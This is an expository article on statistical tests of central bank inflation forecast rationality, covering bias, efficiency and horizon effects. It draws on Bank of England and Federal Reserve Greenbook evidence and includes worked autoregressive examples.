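# Are central bank inflation forecasts rational at short and long horizons?

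## What a rational forecast is and how it is tested

Central banks publish forecasts of inflation, output growth and unemployment up to about three years ahead, usually four times a year. Economists call such a forecast rational if its errors average zero and nobody could have predicted them from what the bank knew when it made the forecast. They have tested forecasts from the Federal Reserve, the Bank of England, the European Central Bank and many others, and the result often depends on the forecast horizon, the time between making a forecast and the period it describes. A bank's forecasts can pass for the next quarter or two and fail for the quarters one to three years out. Economists disagree about how much of that pattern is real and what causes it.

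Central banks look so far ahead because monetary policy works slowly. In *Central Bank Forecasting*, a survey covering the Federal Reserve and the central banks of the euro area, Britain and Canada, Binder and Sekkel (2023) quote the former Bundesbank president Axel Weber, who said that given the lags, "central banks cannot influence current inflation and output". A committee that waited for inflation to leave its target before changing interest rates would act too late, so it has to respond to where inflation is heading. Policy therefore depends most on forecasts at longer horizons, which are the hardest to make.

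According to the Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026), staff forecast the quarter just ended and the current one using purely statistical models, with monthly official figures and business surveys as inputs. The forecast for the current quarter is called a nowcast. For consumer prices, whose official data arrive sooner, staff use the statistical models for one more quarter. Beyond that, they rely on COMPASS, a structural model whose equations describe how households, firms and policymakers behave. In these equations, for example, strong demand pushes up prices. Staff use more specialised models for what COMPASS handles badly, such as the labour market. Staff and the Monetary Policy Committee, which sets interest rates, then adjust the results by judgement. They also take some inputs as given, including a path for interest rates.

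Binder and Sekkel describe much the same mixture of models and judgement at all four banks in their survey. Because of this mixture, a test at one quarter and a test at eight quarters examine different parts of the forecasting process. If a structural model misstates a relationship in the economy, the error will barely affect the nowcast but will have its full effect on the forecast two years ahead.

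### Bias, efficiency and rationality

The forecast error is the outturn minus the forecast, so a positive error means the forecast was too low. Writing $y_t$ for inflation in quarter $t$ and $\hat y_{t|t-h}$ for the forecast of it made $h$ quarters earlier,

$$e_{t|t-h} = y_t - \hat y_{t|t-h}.$$

In November 2021 the Bank of England forecast inflation of 3.4% for the last quarter of 2022. Inflation turned out to be 10.8%, an error of 7.4 percentage points at a horizon of four quarters. Figures in *Learning from forecast errors* (Abiry, Hurley and colleagues, 2026) show that the Bank revised its forecast for that quarter to 5.8%, then 10.2%, then 13.1%, and finally to a nowcast of 10.9%. These four revisions and the small error left in the nowcast add up to the original 7.4 points. Revisions and the remaining error always add up this way, so economists can look for irrationality in the revisions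 as well as in the errors.

A forecast is unbiased if its errors average zero. The simplest test regresses the errors at one horizon on a constant and divides the estimate, which is just the average error, by its standard error:

$$e_{t|t-h} = \delta_h + u_t, \qquad t = \hat\delta_h / \mathrm{SE}(\hat\delta_h).$$

If $\delta_h$ differs from zero, the bank could have improved its forecasts by adding the same number to all of them.

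An average of zero can conceal a good deal. Suppose that a bank forecasts 2% on average and inflation averages 2%, but forecasts of 4% tend to precede inflation of 3% and forecasts of 1% tend to precede 1.5%. The errors cancel, yet anyone who had noticed the pattern could have shrunk each forecast towards 2% and done better. Mincer and Zarnowitz (1969), in *The Evaluation of Economic Forecasts*, proposed the regression that catches this, with outturns on the left and forecasts on the right:

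$$y_{t+h} = \alpha_h + \beta_h\,\hat y_{t+h|t} + u_{t+h}.$$

A rational forecast gives $\alpha_h = 0$ and $\beta_h = 1$, and economists test the two restrictions together. In the example, the intercept is 1 and the slope is one half. Forecasts vary too much when the slope is below one and too little when it is above one. Because the mean-error test and the Mincer–Zarnowitz test can disagree, some studies, such as *Are the Bank of Korea's Inflation Forecasts Biased Toward the Target?* (2025), run both at every horizon.

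The regression also splits the mean squared error into three parts:

$$E(e^2) = [E(e)]^2 + (1-\beta)^2\,\sigma^2_{\hat y} + (1-\rho^2)\,\sigma^2_{y}.$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\hat y}$ and $\sigma^2_y$ are the variances of forecasts and outturns, and $\rho$ is the correlation between them. The first term comes from bias, the second from a wrong slope, and the third is the error that remains after correcting both. Mincer and Zarnowitz applied this to American business forecasts from the 1950s and early 1960s. One group of forecasters predicted average annual consumer spending of $287.6 billion, against an actual average of $296.4 billion, and bias made up 76% of its mean squared error. The same group got the average level of business investment nearly right, at $32.0 billion against $32.6 billion, but the slope was about 0.6, and this accounted for 44% of the mean squared error.

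Mincer and Zarnowitz called a forecast efficient if its errors are uncorrelated with the forecast itself. They reserved "rational", a term from the economist John Muth, for efficient forecasts that are also unbiased and use all available information. Later work widened efficiency to include this use of information, so that a forecast is efficient if no information available when the bank made it predicts the error. Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, borrowed a distinction between weak and strong efficiency from the study of financial markets. Weak efficiency refers only to the forecaster's own past forecasts and errors, which the forecaster certainly had, while strong efficiency refers to all available information.

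Nordhaus's own test works on revisions. If a bank uses its information fully, it changes its forecast only when news arrives, and news is by definition unpredictable. A bank that knows in February that it will probably raise its forecast again in May should raise it the whole way in February. Let $R_{t|v} = \hat y_{t|v} - \hat y_{t|v-1}$ be the revision made in round $v$ to the forecast for quarter $t$. The version that Abiry and colleagues use at the Bank of England regresses the last revision on the five before it:

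$$R_{t|t} = \alpha + \sum_{i=1}^{5}\beta_i R_{t|t-i} + u_t.$$

Under weak efficiency, every $\beta_i$ is zero. Positive coefficients suggest smoothing, where the forecaster incorporates news gradually. Nordhaus looked at macroeconomic, energy and oil-price forecasts and found revisions positively correlated in 50 of 51 tests, so smoothing was not confined to central banks. A related test regresses the forecast error on the latest revision. A positive coefficient in that regression means that the forecaster revised in the right direction but by too little.

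Strong efficiency is harder to test, because a regression cannot include everything a central bank knew. Researchers pick a few variables, such as the unemployment rate, the oil price or the bank's own wage forecast, and check whether they predict the error in the inflation forecast. Finding one that does is evidence against strong efficiency, but even if none does, other information the bank had might still predict the error.

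All of these tests assume that the forecaster wants to minimise the average squared error. The forecast that does this is the mean of the possible outcomes, and only a forecast of the mean should have errors that average zero. A bank that minded an inflation overshoot more than an undershoot might deliberately bias its forecasts and so fail the tests. A milder version of the problem arises at the Bank of England, whose headline forecast since the early 2000s has been the most likely outcome. This differs from the mean when the risks lean to one side, though Abiry and colleagues report that the gap has usually been small.

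### Inaccurate, uninformative and irrational forecasts

Large errors are easy to mistake for irrational ones. A simple model of inflation keeps them apart. Let $x_t$ be the gap between inflation and its target, in percentage points, and suppose that four fifths of the gap survives from one quarter to the next, plus an unpredictable shock with variance 1:

$$x_{t+1} = 0.8\,x_t + \varepsilon_{t+1}.$$

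Economists call this an autoregression. A forecaster who knows the equation and today's gap can do no better than predict $0.8^h x_t$ for $h$ quarters ahead. If inflation is now 2 points above target, the best forecast is a gap of 1.6 points next quarter, 0.8 in a year and 0.3 in two years. The error consists of the shocks that arrive in the meantime, each faded by its age, so its mean squared value is

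$$\mathrm{MSE}_h = 1 + 0.64 + 0.64^2 + \dots + 0.64^{h-1} = \frac{1-0.64^h}{0.36}.$$

The variance of the forecast error rises quickly at first and then flattens out just below 2.78, the variance of the gap. The forecast explains a share $0.64^h$ of that variance at horizon $h$. The table compares the best forecast with two worse ones, one that always predicts inflation will be on target and one that always adds half a point to the best forecast.

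| Quarters ahead | Best forecast: mean squared error | Best forecast: variance explained | "Always on target": mean squared error | Best forecast plus half a point: mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 64% | 2.78 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 2.31 | 17% | 2.78 | 2.56 |
| 8 | 2.70 | 3% | 2.78 | 2.95 |
| 12 | 2.76 | 0.5% | 2.78 | 3.01 |

At eight quarters, the best forecast is rational even though it typically misses by 1.6 points and is close to uninformative, explaining only 3% of the variation in inflation. The forecaster who adds half a point is irrational at every horizon, yet that forecaster's one-quarter forecasts typically miss by 1.25 points, making them far more accurate than anyone's rational forecasts a year ahead. Even an ideal forecaster's errors grow with the horizon and then level off, so this pattern alone is not evidence that a central bank's forecasts are irrational.

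One of the three forecasters always predicts the target. These forecasts are unbiased at every horizon. At one quarter they are badly inefficient, because the forecaster ignores today's gap, which predicts the error. At twelve quarters, ignoring the gap raises the error only from 2.76 to 2.78. A bank whose three-year forecast is always 2% may therefore be close to rational, even though the forecast gives readers very little information.

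Forecasts can also be unbiased and still have a Mincer–Zarnowitz slope other than one. Suppose a forecaster believes that half of the gap between inflation and its target survives each quarter, when in fact four fifths does. The forecasts return to target too fast, but their errors still average zero. The slope is 1.6 at one quarter and about 6.6 at four, where the mean squared error is 2.65, compared with 2.31 for the best possible forecast. At eight quarters the slope reaches 43, but the mean squared error is only 0.07 above the minimum. The slope is therefore a poor guide to how much a mistake matters at long horizons, and it should be read alongside the mean squared error.

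### Why long-horizon tests are weak

The Bank of England's evaluation covers 2015 to 2025. Abiry and colleagues have 42 inflation errors at one quarter ahead and 31 at twelve quarters, but the twelve-quarter errors overlap. For example, the three-year forecasts of February and May 2019 share eleven of their twelve quarters of news, and both missed the pandemic and the start of the surge in energy prices. The 31 forecasts date from February 2015 to August 2022, so at most three of them can have errors with no shock in common, for instance those from February 2015, February 2018 and February 2021.

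Successive forecasts cover overlapping periods, so their errors are correlated even when each forecast is the best possible. In the model above, successive twelve-quarter-ahead errors of the best forecast have a correlation of 0.8. This correlation is not evidence of inefficiency, because the forecaster does not yet know the error in last quarter's forecast when making this quarter's. Only correlation with errors already known when the forecast is made is evidence of inefficiency, and at a horizon of $h$ quarters those errors come from forecasts made at least $h$ quarters earlier.

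The overlap makes the usual standard errors too small. If 31 errors of this size were independent, their average would have a standard error of 0.30 points. With the overlap, the standard error is 0.79, so the 31 errors carry about as much information on bias as four or five independent ones. A researcher who used the ordinary formula would find "significant" bias in a rational forecast nearly half the time, instead of the intended one time in twenty.

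Instead of using the ordinary formula for the standard error, researchers usually estimate the correlation between neighbouring errors and widen the standard error to match. Abiry and colleagues include correlations as many quarters back as the forecast horizon. At twelve quarters, that means estimating a dozen correlations from 31 observations, so the correction is itself unreliable. Chen and Lai (2026), in *Self-normalized tests for multistep conditional predictive ability*, report that tests comparing two forecasts with the same kind of correction can reject a true hypothesis too often in small samples, particularly at long horizons. Financial economists met the problem earlier in regressions that try to predict stock returns over several years, where observations overlap as they do in long-horizon inflation forecasts. Boudoukh, Israel and Richardson (2019), in *Long-Horizon Predictability*,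 found that overlapping observations add only marginal information and that the usual adjustments leave test statistics greatly overstated. In *Biases in Long-Horizon Predictive Regressions* (2020), they also found that the coefficients themselves can be more biased with overlapping data than without, despite the larger number of observations.

A rejection of rationality at three years should therefore carry less weight. The reported p-value is probably too small, and a single episode may account for the whole result. The Bank of England says of its own record that if the shocks in a short period happen to fall mostly on one side, as they did after 2021, errors will look biased in hindsight however good the forecasts were. A partial check is to run a mechanical model over the same years. If its forecasts show the same bias, bad luck becomes a more plausible explanation, although the model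 and the bank may share a flaw.

A failure to reject is even weaker evidence of rationality. In the model, a test with the correct standard error would detect a half-point bias at twelve quarters only about one time in ten. To be detected four times in five, the bias would have to be roughly 2.2 points, which is more than a typical 2% inflation target. At one quarter, with 42 errors, 0.43 points would be enough. Tests of the Mincer–Zarnowitz slope are weaker, because the slope is hard to estimate when forecasts hardly vary. Its standard error rises from 0.12 at one quarter to 2.6 at twelve, even before allowing for overlap.

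These two weaknesses have opposite effects on long-horizon tests. Low power makes the tests easier to pass, so it cannot explain why a bank passes at short horizons and fails at long ones. Standard errors that are too small can explain this, and so can one very large shock. Some researchers respond by testing all horizons together, and others leave out the longest ones. The Bank of Korea study, for example, omits the longest horizons for which the bank publishes forecasts because there are so few observations.

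### Which version of the data

Every test compares forecasts with an outturn, and some variables have several outturns because their figures are revised. The version of a statistic published at a given date is called a data vintage. The choice of vintage hardly matters for consumer prices, because Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) does not revise its official inflation figures after publication. The Bank of England uses a seasonally adjusted version in its evaluations, which does change as the seasonal pattern is re-estimated, but only by hundredths of a percentage point. For example, inflation in the last quarter of 2022 went from 10.74% in the first vintage to 10.78% nearly three years later. The choice matters more for price indices taken from the national accounts, such as the GDP deflator, because statisticians revise them along with GDP.

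The ONS revises its GDP estimates a great deal. Walton and Dey-Chowdhury (2026), in *Managing the trade-off between timeliness and accuracy in producing our best estimates*, explain that it publishes its first estimate six weeks after a quarter ends and takes about three years to reach a final one as fuller surveys and tax records come in. Since 2000 the average revision to quarterly growth, ignoring sign, has been 0.3 percentage points, while growth has averaged 0.4%. In recessions and recoveries the average revision is 0.5 points. Some revisions occur because assumptions fail when the economy is under stress. For early estimates, the ONS uses firms' turnover as a guide to the value they add, but firms economised on inputs when input prices soared after the pandemic. The ONS learned this only from the annual surveys, and then raised its estimate of growth in 2022.

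A revision can hurt a forecast in two ways. Staff may have misread the economy because the figures in front of them were wrong. And a forecast of growth over four quarters builds in data for quarters already past, so a later change to those quarters turns into a forecast error even if the staff foresaw the rest correctly. For its forecasts since August 2021 the Bank of England reports results on both bases:

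| Nowcasts since August 2021 | Against first data | Against data about three years old, or the latest available |
|---|---|---|
| GDP growth: average error | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| GDP growth: root mean squared error | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| Inflation: average error | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Inflation: root mean squared error | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The root mean squared error is the square root of the average squared error and measures the typical size of a miss. The same GDP nowcasts are unbiased when judged against one data vintage but nearly a percentage point too low on average when judged against the other, while the inflation results are the same with either vintage.

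Forecasts can be compared with early or later estimates of the data, and neither choice is simply correct. Mincer and Zarnowitz used the first annual estimates. Abiry and colleagues wait three years where they can, because by then the ONS has reconciled its separate measures of GDP at least twice, but a longer wait makes it more likely that the definition has changed. The ONS recently raised its estimate of companies' research spending, which raised the level of GDP, and no forecaster working before then was trying to predict the revised figure. First estimates are fairer for judging how well staff anticipated the numbers they were about to see, while mature estimates are better for judging whether the bank understood the economy, provided the data have in fact matured. The ONS planned to re-estimate GDP for 2022 and 2023 again in September 2026, and to fully reconcile 2024 for the first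 time, so output forecast errors for the years after the pandemic are still provisional, unlike the inflation errors.

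## The Federal Reserve's inflation forecasts across changes of policy regime

The Federal Reserve staff's inflation forecasts are one of the longest records available for testing. The staff prepare forecasts before each meeting of the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets American interest rates, in a document long known as the Greenbook. The Fed releases it after about five years. The record begins in 1965, but staff began forecasting consumer prices more than ten years later, so most studies use the forecast of the GDP deflator. Most compare the forecasts with an early version of the data, published within a few months.

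American inflation rose in the late 1960s and 1970s and fell in the 1980s and 1990s, and the Fed's policy regime changed during this period. The Fed staff's inflation forecasts pass the usual tests of rationality over the whole period but fail them over long stretches of it.

### Romer and Romer's comparison with private forecasters

Romer and Romer (2000), in *Federal Reserve Information and the Behavior of Interest Rates*, asked whether the Fed has information about inflation that the public lacks. If it does, investors might take a rise in interest rates as a sign that the Fed expects higher inflation. That could explain why long-term interest rates typically rise when the Fed tightens policy, even though tighter policy should lower inflation in the long run.

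The Greenbooks they used run from November 1965 to late 1991, with forecasts typically reaching five or six quarters ahead. They ran a Mincer–Zarnowitz regression at each horizon, with standard errors corrected for overlapping errors, and found no evidence against rationality. They also found no evidence against the rationality of three private forecasts: the consultancy Data Resources' forecast, the Blue Chip consensus of about 50 business economists, and the Survey of Professional Forecasters.

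Rational forecasts can still differ in how much information they use. To compare them, Romer and Romer regressed the private forecaster's error on the gap between the Fed's forecast $\hat y^F$ and the private one $\hat y^P$:

$$y_{t+h} - \hat y^{P}_{t+h|t} = \alpha + \beta\,(\hat y^{F}_{t+h|t} - \hat y^{P}_{t+h|t}) + u_{t+h}.$$

The Fed's forecast adds nothing to the private one if $\beta$ is zero, while a $\beta$ of one means that inflation differs from the private forecast, on average, by the full gap between the two forecasts, so the private one deserves no weight once the Fed's is known. *Federal Reserve Private Information and the Behavior of Interest Rates* (Romer and Romer, 1996), the working paper behind the article, reported estimates typically between 1 and 1.5 at horizons beyond the current quarter, nearly all significant at the 1% level.

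The most influential observations came from the early 1980s, when Fed staff correctly predicted a sharp fall in inflation and private forecasters did not. Yet the estimated weight on the Fed's forecast stayed around one when Romer and Romer dropped October 1979 to December 1984. It also barely changed when they put the Fed at a disadvantage by using its forecast from the month before the private one. They also ran a harder test, comparing the Fed with two or three private forecasts at once. The Fed's forecast added essentially nothing for the current quarter, but its weight was about 0.7 one quarter ahead and close to one at every longer horizon.

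The Fed's advantage in forecasting inflation was therefore greatest at the longer horizons, which matter most for policy. But a comparison with other forecasters cannot show that the Fed's forecasts were rational. If all forecasters made the same mistake about where inflation was heading, the Fed could beat the others by a wide margin and still be wrong in a predictable direction.

### Where the advantage came from and whether it lasted

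Faust and Wright (2007), in *Comparing Greenbook and Reduced Form Forecasts using a Large Realtime Dataset*, compared the staff's forecasts with statistical ones, using the data available at the time of each Greenbook from 1980 to 2000. For inflation, the best methods using many data series beat those that used only past inflation, and the Greenbook beat them all. For GDP growth, most of the Greenbook's advantage came from the staff's knowledge of the current quarter. Once Faust and Wright allowed for that, the Greenbook was little better than a simple autoregression. They did not attribute the inflation advantage to knowledge of the current quarter, and doing so would fit poorly with Romer and Romer's finding that this advantage was weakest in the current quarter.

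Inside knowledge of monetary policy could also explain the Fed's advantage. Romer and Romer thought this unlikely, because policy takes at least three or four quarters to affect inflation and the Fed's forecasts were already more accurate one or two quarters ahead. They also argued that if staff forecast higher inflation than other forecasters only because they knew policy was about to loosen, high Fed forecasts should have come before looser policy. In their data, high forecasts tended to come before tighter policy, though the relationship was often only marginally significant. They attributed the advantage to the resources the Fed devotes to forecasting.

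Guisinger, McCracken and Owyang (2025), in *Reconsidering the Fed's Inflation Forecasting Advantage*, developed two ways of giving private forecasters the Fed's knowledge of future policy. They attributed roughly 25% of the difference in mean squared error between private and Fed forecasts to that knowledge. With it, private forecasts contained information that the Fed's lacked, so ignoring them was no longer the best strategy. Policy knowledge mattered more than Romer and Romer had supposed, but most of the Fed's advantage must have had some other source.

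The Fed's lead over private forecasters has since disappeared. Rossi and Sekhposyan (2014), in *Forecast Rationality Tests in the Presence of Instabilities*, repeated Romer and Romer's comparison over successive 15-year windows and found that the evidence for a Fed advantage came mostly from the earlier windows and weakened after 2003. Chudik and Martínez García, in *Fed's forecasting edge ebbed prepandemic, persisted in downside inflation surprises* (2026), compared forecasts of consumer price inflation over the next four quarters in 318 staff documents from July 1980 to December 2019. The mean squared error was 1.63 for the staff and 1.58 for Blue Chip, even though the Blue Chip survey often came out a few days earlier. A simple average of the two forecasts had a lower error than either, at 1.54. Staff forecasts were more accurate in the early part of the sample, and Blue Chip's were generally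 more accurate from the early 2000s, when staff worried about deflation and forecast inflation badly.

### Opposite biases before and after 1979

Paul Volcker became chairman of the Fed in August 1979 and made reducing inflation the priority. Romer and Romer's sample covers almost fourteen years before that date and a little over twelve after it. *Bias in Federal Reserve inflation forecasts* (Capistrán, 2008) examines the two periods separately and finds that staff systematically under-predicted inflation from the end of 1968 until Volcker's appointment, and over-predicted it from then until mid-1998. The average errors in the two periods had opposite signs and nearly cancelled when combined, so the forecasts looked unbiased.

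The working paper, which the same economist issued as Capistrán Carmona (2005), covers horizons from the current quarter to four quarters ahead. Over the full sample, the average error is slightly negative at every horizon but significant only at three quarters. Capistrán then searched for changes in the average error without specifying their dates in advance, and found two, around the start of 1975 and around the end of 1979. The first marks the end of some very large errors, of up to five and a half percentage points, in the years of the first oil shock. After it, errors were smaller but still positive on average until around 1979, when the average turned negative.

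After 1979, the Federal Reserve's over-prediction of inflation was significant at every horizon, averaging about half a percentage point in data from the time and up to three quarters of a point in later vintages. The estimates for the earlier years are less secure because they rest on few observations and only some are significant in the early vintages.

Over the full sample, the forecasts appeared inefficient because past errors helped to predict later ones, which suggests that staff failed to learn from their mistakes. Splitting the sample also removed almost all of this predictability. Past errors had predicted later ones mainly because both reflected the same bias. But Capistrán found that after 1979 the Survey of Professional Forecasters contained information missing from the Greenbook at the two shortest horizons. For the current quarter, the best forecast was roughly an average of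 the survey and the Greenbook.

### Testing over rolling windows

Splitting the sample at 1979 after seeing a chart of the errors can produce a significant result by luck. Rossi and Sekhposyan devised a test that does not require choosing a break date in advance. They take the Greenbook forecasts for 1968 to 2008 and regress the forecast error on a constant and the forecast, which is the Mincer–Zarnowitz regression with the forecast subtracted from both sides. If the forecasts are rational, both coefficients should be zero. They run this regression on a window of 60 quarters and calculate a Wald statistic, which measures how far the two coefficients are from zero relative to their precision. They then move the window forward one quarter at a time to the end of the sample, and base the test on the largest statistic.

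The largest of a hundred statistics will often be high by chance, so the hurdle has to be higher. With two coefficients, an ordinary Wald test at the 5% level has a critical value of about 6. For the largest statistic across the windows it is between about 11 and 13. The Greenbook results are:

| Quarters ahead | Full sample (critical value about 6) | Largest window (critical value about 11 to 13) |
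|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.02 | 40.17 |
| 1 | 0.16 | 77.36 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 46.89 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 49.41 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 41.59 |
| 5 | 0.22 | 37.88 |

The full-sample test does not come close to rejecting rationality at any horizon, but the rolling test rejects it at every horizon, including the current quarter. The rolling test statistics are so large that modest flaws in the standard errors would not change the result, and they do not tend to rise with the horizon. The Fed's forecasts therefore do not simply pass at short horizons and fail at long ones.

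Opposite biases cancel in a full-sample test, and they also make the errors more variable, which widens the standard error around an average that is already near zero. Rossi and Sekhposyan simulated 100 forecasts of a series whose average was at first two standard deviations of its shocks above zero and later two below. The full-sample test rejected unbiasedness in 0.3% of trials, less often than the 5% expected for a rational forecast. The rolling test rejected it in 19%, so it also missed the bias in most trials. When the average stayed at the higher level throughout, the rolling test rejected unbiasedness in 57% of trials, compared with 90% for the full-sample test, because each window uses only part of the data.

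Rossi and Sekhposyan report failures of rationality at the beginning and end of the 1990s and again around 2005, with a recovery in the early 2000s. Each date is the end of a 15-year window, so a failure in 1990 reflects forecasts made since the mid-1970s. No window ends before 1983. With windows of 25 quarters, the failures start earlier and reflect the under-prediction of inflation in the 1970s.

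### What a misjudged long-run mean does at each horizon

A mistake about the policy regime can produce biases like these. Suppose that inflation closes 10% of the gap from its long-run mean $\mu$ each quarter, apart from an unpredictable shock:

$$y_{t+1} = \mu + 0.9\,(y_t - \mu) + \varepsilon_{t+1}.$$

The best forecast $h$ quarters ahead puts a weight of $0.9^h$ on today's inflation and the remaining weight, $1 - 0.9^h$, on the long-run mean. Now let the forecaster know everything except that mean, and believe it to be $\hat\mu$. On average, the forecast will be too high by

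$$(1 - 0.9^h)\,(\hat\mu - \mu).$$

The long-run mean depends on the inflation rate that policymakers aim at or tolerate. If they become stricter and the forecaster does not notice, $\hat\mu$ is too high and so are the forecasts. If they become more tolerant and the forecaster does not notice, the forecasts are too low. The table shows the case where $\hat\mu$ is 2 points too high and the shocks have a variance of 1.

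| Quarters ahead | Average over-prediction | Typical error from shocks alone | Share of mean squared error due to bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 4% |
| 4 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 14% |
| 8 | 1.14 | 2.07 | 23% |
| 12 | 1.44 | 2.20 | 30% |

A one-quarter forecast depends almost entirely on current inflation, so the mistake about the mean adds only a small bias that is nearly undetectable among the shocks. A three-year forecast depends mostly on the assumed mean, so its bias is nearly three quarters of the mistake. Real forecasts probably have even less of this bias at the shortest horizons, where staff rely on incoming data.

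A larger bias is not necessarily easier to detect. Over twelve quarters, shocks accumulate in the same proportions as the mistake about the mean, so the bias and its correct standard error grow together. With 60 quarters of forecasts and correct standard errors, the expected bias is about 1.6 standard errors from zero at every horizon in the table, and a test would detect it only about one time in three. If a researcher ignored the overlap between errors, the bias would still appear to be about 1.6 standard errors from zero at one quarter, but about 5 at twelve. The forecasts would then seem to pass the test at the short horizon and fail badly at the long one. The bias at twelve quarters would be real, but much of the difference in significance would come from faulty standard errors.

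### Asymmetric costs or slow learning

Capistrán proposed that the biases were deliberate. In his model, the Fed sets interest rates so that its inflation forecast equals its target, which is unpublished and can change over time. If the Fed is more concerned about inflation above target than below it, it sets policy as a precaution so that inflation comes in below target on average, while the forecast stays at the target. The forecasts are then too high on average, but rational given the Fed's greater concern about inflation above target.

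To measure the costs, Capistrán multiplied the squared error by $\phi$ when the forecast was too low and by $1-\phi$ when it was too high. The forecasts that minimise the average cost satisfy

$$E(e) = (1-2\phi)\,E|e|.$$

If under-prediction and over-prediction cause equal losses, $\phi = 0.5$ and the average error is zero. For the years from 1979, he estimated $\phi$ at 0.80 (standard error 0.05), which makes the loss from under-prediction four times the loss from over-prediction. For the earlier years he estimated 0.25, which makes the loss from under-prediction only a third as large as the loss from over-prediction, but this estimate rests on 41 observations at two short horizons.

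These estimates cannot confirm the theory by themselves, because almost any steady bias corresponds to some value of $\phi$. Capistrán therefore tested whether past errors, the private consensus forecast or disagreement among private forecasters could predict the errors that remained after allowing for asymmetric loss. None of them could, and he concluded that the Fed had used its information efficiently. The theory also implies a larger bias when inflation is more uncertain, and Capistrán found that staff errors were related to disagreement among private forecasters in the expected direction. But his regression had no constant, and disagreement is always positive, so a fixed over-prediction of half a point would have produced the same sign.

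Staff write the Greenbook in confidence for the FOMC, which has to weigh the risks. If they raised the inflation forecast as a precaution, they would mislead the committee, which could be cautious without their help.

The rival explanation is slow learning. Rossi and Sekhposyan point out that forecasters struggle to tell a change of regime from a run of unusual quarters, and that their forecasts can look irrational until they can. Both biases would then come from mistakes like the one in the worked example, as staff would have been slow to see the long-run mean rise before 1979 and fall afterwards.

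Capistrán objected that learning does not easily explain why the biases lasted so long and changed sign. Nineteen years is a long time to misread a single change of policy, but such a lasting bias is less surprising if the long-run mean kept moving. Suppose the mean fell by 0.08 points a quarter, about six points over nineteen years, and the forecaster corrected 5% of the remaining mistake each quarter. The mistake would settle at 1.6 points, and the over-prediction at four quarters would be a little more than half a point, close to what Capistrán found. A mean that rose before 1979 and fell afterwards would also explain the change of sign.

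Slow learning and asymmetric loss imply different patterns of bias across horizons. In the worked example, if the shocks follow a normal distribution, a forecaster who weighs under-prediction four times as heavily as over-prediction would over-predict by 0.55 points at one quarter, 0.95 at four, 1.14 at eight and 1.21 at twelve. The bias at eight quarters is the same as that from misjudging the mean by 2 points. At one quarter it is nearly three times the bias from the misjudged mean, because even a short forecast is uncertain enough for this forecaster to shade it upward. A researcher who mistook slow learning for asymmetric loss would therefore find that the relative weight on under-prediction rose with the horizon, from 1.7 at one quarter to 2.7 at four.

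Capistrán's estimates of $\phi$ tend to rise slightly with the horizon, though a formal test does not reject equal values from one to four quarters. The current quarter did not fit with the others, and he left it out of the estimation. This pattern slightly favours learning, but forecasts up to a year ahead are too short to settle the question. After 1979 staff also significantly over-predicted inflation in the current quarter, which learning has trouble explaining because a mistake about the long-run mean should have almost no effect at that horizon.

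Private forecasters provide a better test, because they do not set policy and clients pay them to be accurate. According to Rossi and Sekhposyan, the Survey of Professional Forecasters under-predicted inflation in the 1970s, as the Greenbook did, and both it and Blue Chip over-predicted inflation in the 1980s and 1990s. Caution at the Fed could not easily have caused the private forecasters' errors, while difficulty in recognising a new regime would have affected everyone. More recently, the Chicago Fed's *Forecasting Inflation During the Pandemic* (2025) found that households, professional forecasters and FOMC members all made large errors between 2020 and 2024. The Fed staff's forecasts from the 2022 peak in inflation are not yet public.

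Later years also help to distinguish learning from asymmetric costs, because learning should end once a regime is stable, while a bias due to asymmetric costs should last as long as the costs do. Suppose that under-predicting inflation had been four times as costly as over-predicting it throughout 1980 to 2019. If staff errors were normally distributed and of the size that Chudik and Martínez García report, one in ten would have been below −2.0 points and one in ten above 0.8. The actual figures were −1.84 and 1.61. The comparison is rough, because consumer prices are more volatile than the deflator that Capistrán studied, but an upper figure twice as large as predicted is hard to reconcile with a lasting precaution against under-predicting inflation. The staff's recorded estimates of long-run inflation would be more direct evidence, since the learning explanation requires them to have been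 too low before 1979 and too high for years afterwards.

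## The Federal Reserve's forecasts tested at all horizons together

By the time a quarter ends, Fed staff have usually forecast its inflation rate at least six times, from five quarters ahead to the quarter itself. Most tests of rationality examine one horizon at a time, so they don't compare these forecasts with each other. In *Forecast Rationality Tests Based on Multi-Horizon Bounds*, Patton and Timmermann (2011) derived the relationships that rational forecasts of the same quarter must satisfy and tested whether the staff's Greenbook forecasts satisfy them.

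### How rational forecasts fit together

Staff who forecast inflation two quarters ahead know everything they knew a quarter earlier, when the same period was three quarters away. If they had learned nothing since, they could repeat the old forecast. A rational forecast therefore cannot get worse, on average, as the quarter approaches. For a short horizon $S$ and a longer one $L$,

$$E(e_{t|t-S}^2) \le E(e_{t|t-L}^2).$$

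The forecasts themselves must vary less at longer horizons. The outturn is the forecast plus the error, and for a rational forecast the two are uncorrelated, so their variances add up:

$$V(y_t) = V(\hat y_{t|t-h}) + E(e_{t|t-h}^2).$$

The variance of inflation on the left is the same at every horizon, so the forecast's variance must be smaller when the error's variance is larger. In the earlier example, where four fifths of the inflation gap persists each quarter, the gap has a variance of 2.78. One quarter ahead, the best forecast accounts for 1.78 of that variance and the error for 1.00. Eight quarters ahead, the best forecast accounts for only 0.08 and the error for 2.70.

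Revisions have to obey a limit too. Let $d$ be the total revision between the long horizon and the short one. The new error is the old error minus the revision, so

$$E(e_{t|t-S}^2) = E(e_{t|t-L}^2) - 2E(e_{t|t-L}\,d) + E(d^2).$$

The revision improves the forecast only if $E(d^2)$ is no larger than $2E(e_{t|t-L}\,d)$. A rational revision averages zero and is uncorrelated with the forecast it replaces, so the outturn can stand in for the old error:

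$$V(d) \le 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(y_t, d).$$

The bound means that at least half of a typical revision has to show up in the outturn. If staff raise a forecast from 2% to 3% and inflation turns out to be 2.4%, the revision has changed the error from 0.4 points to −0.6. On average, all of a rational revision shows up, which is more than the bound requires. Random noise in the forecasts raises the variance of revisions without raising their covariance with the outturn, so the bound is good at detecting it.

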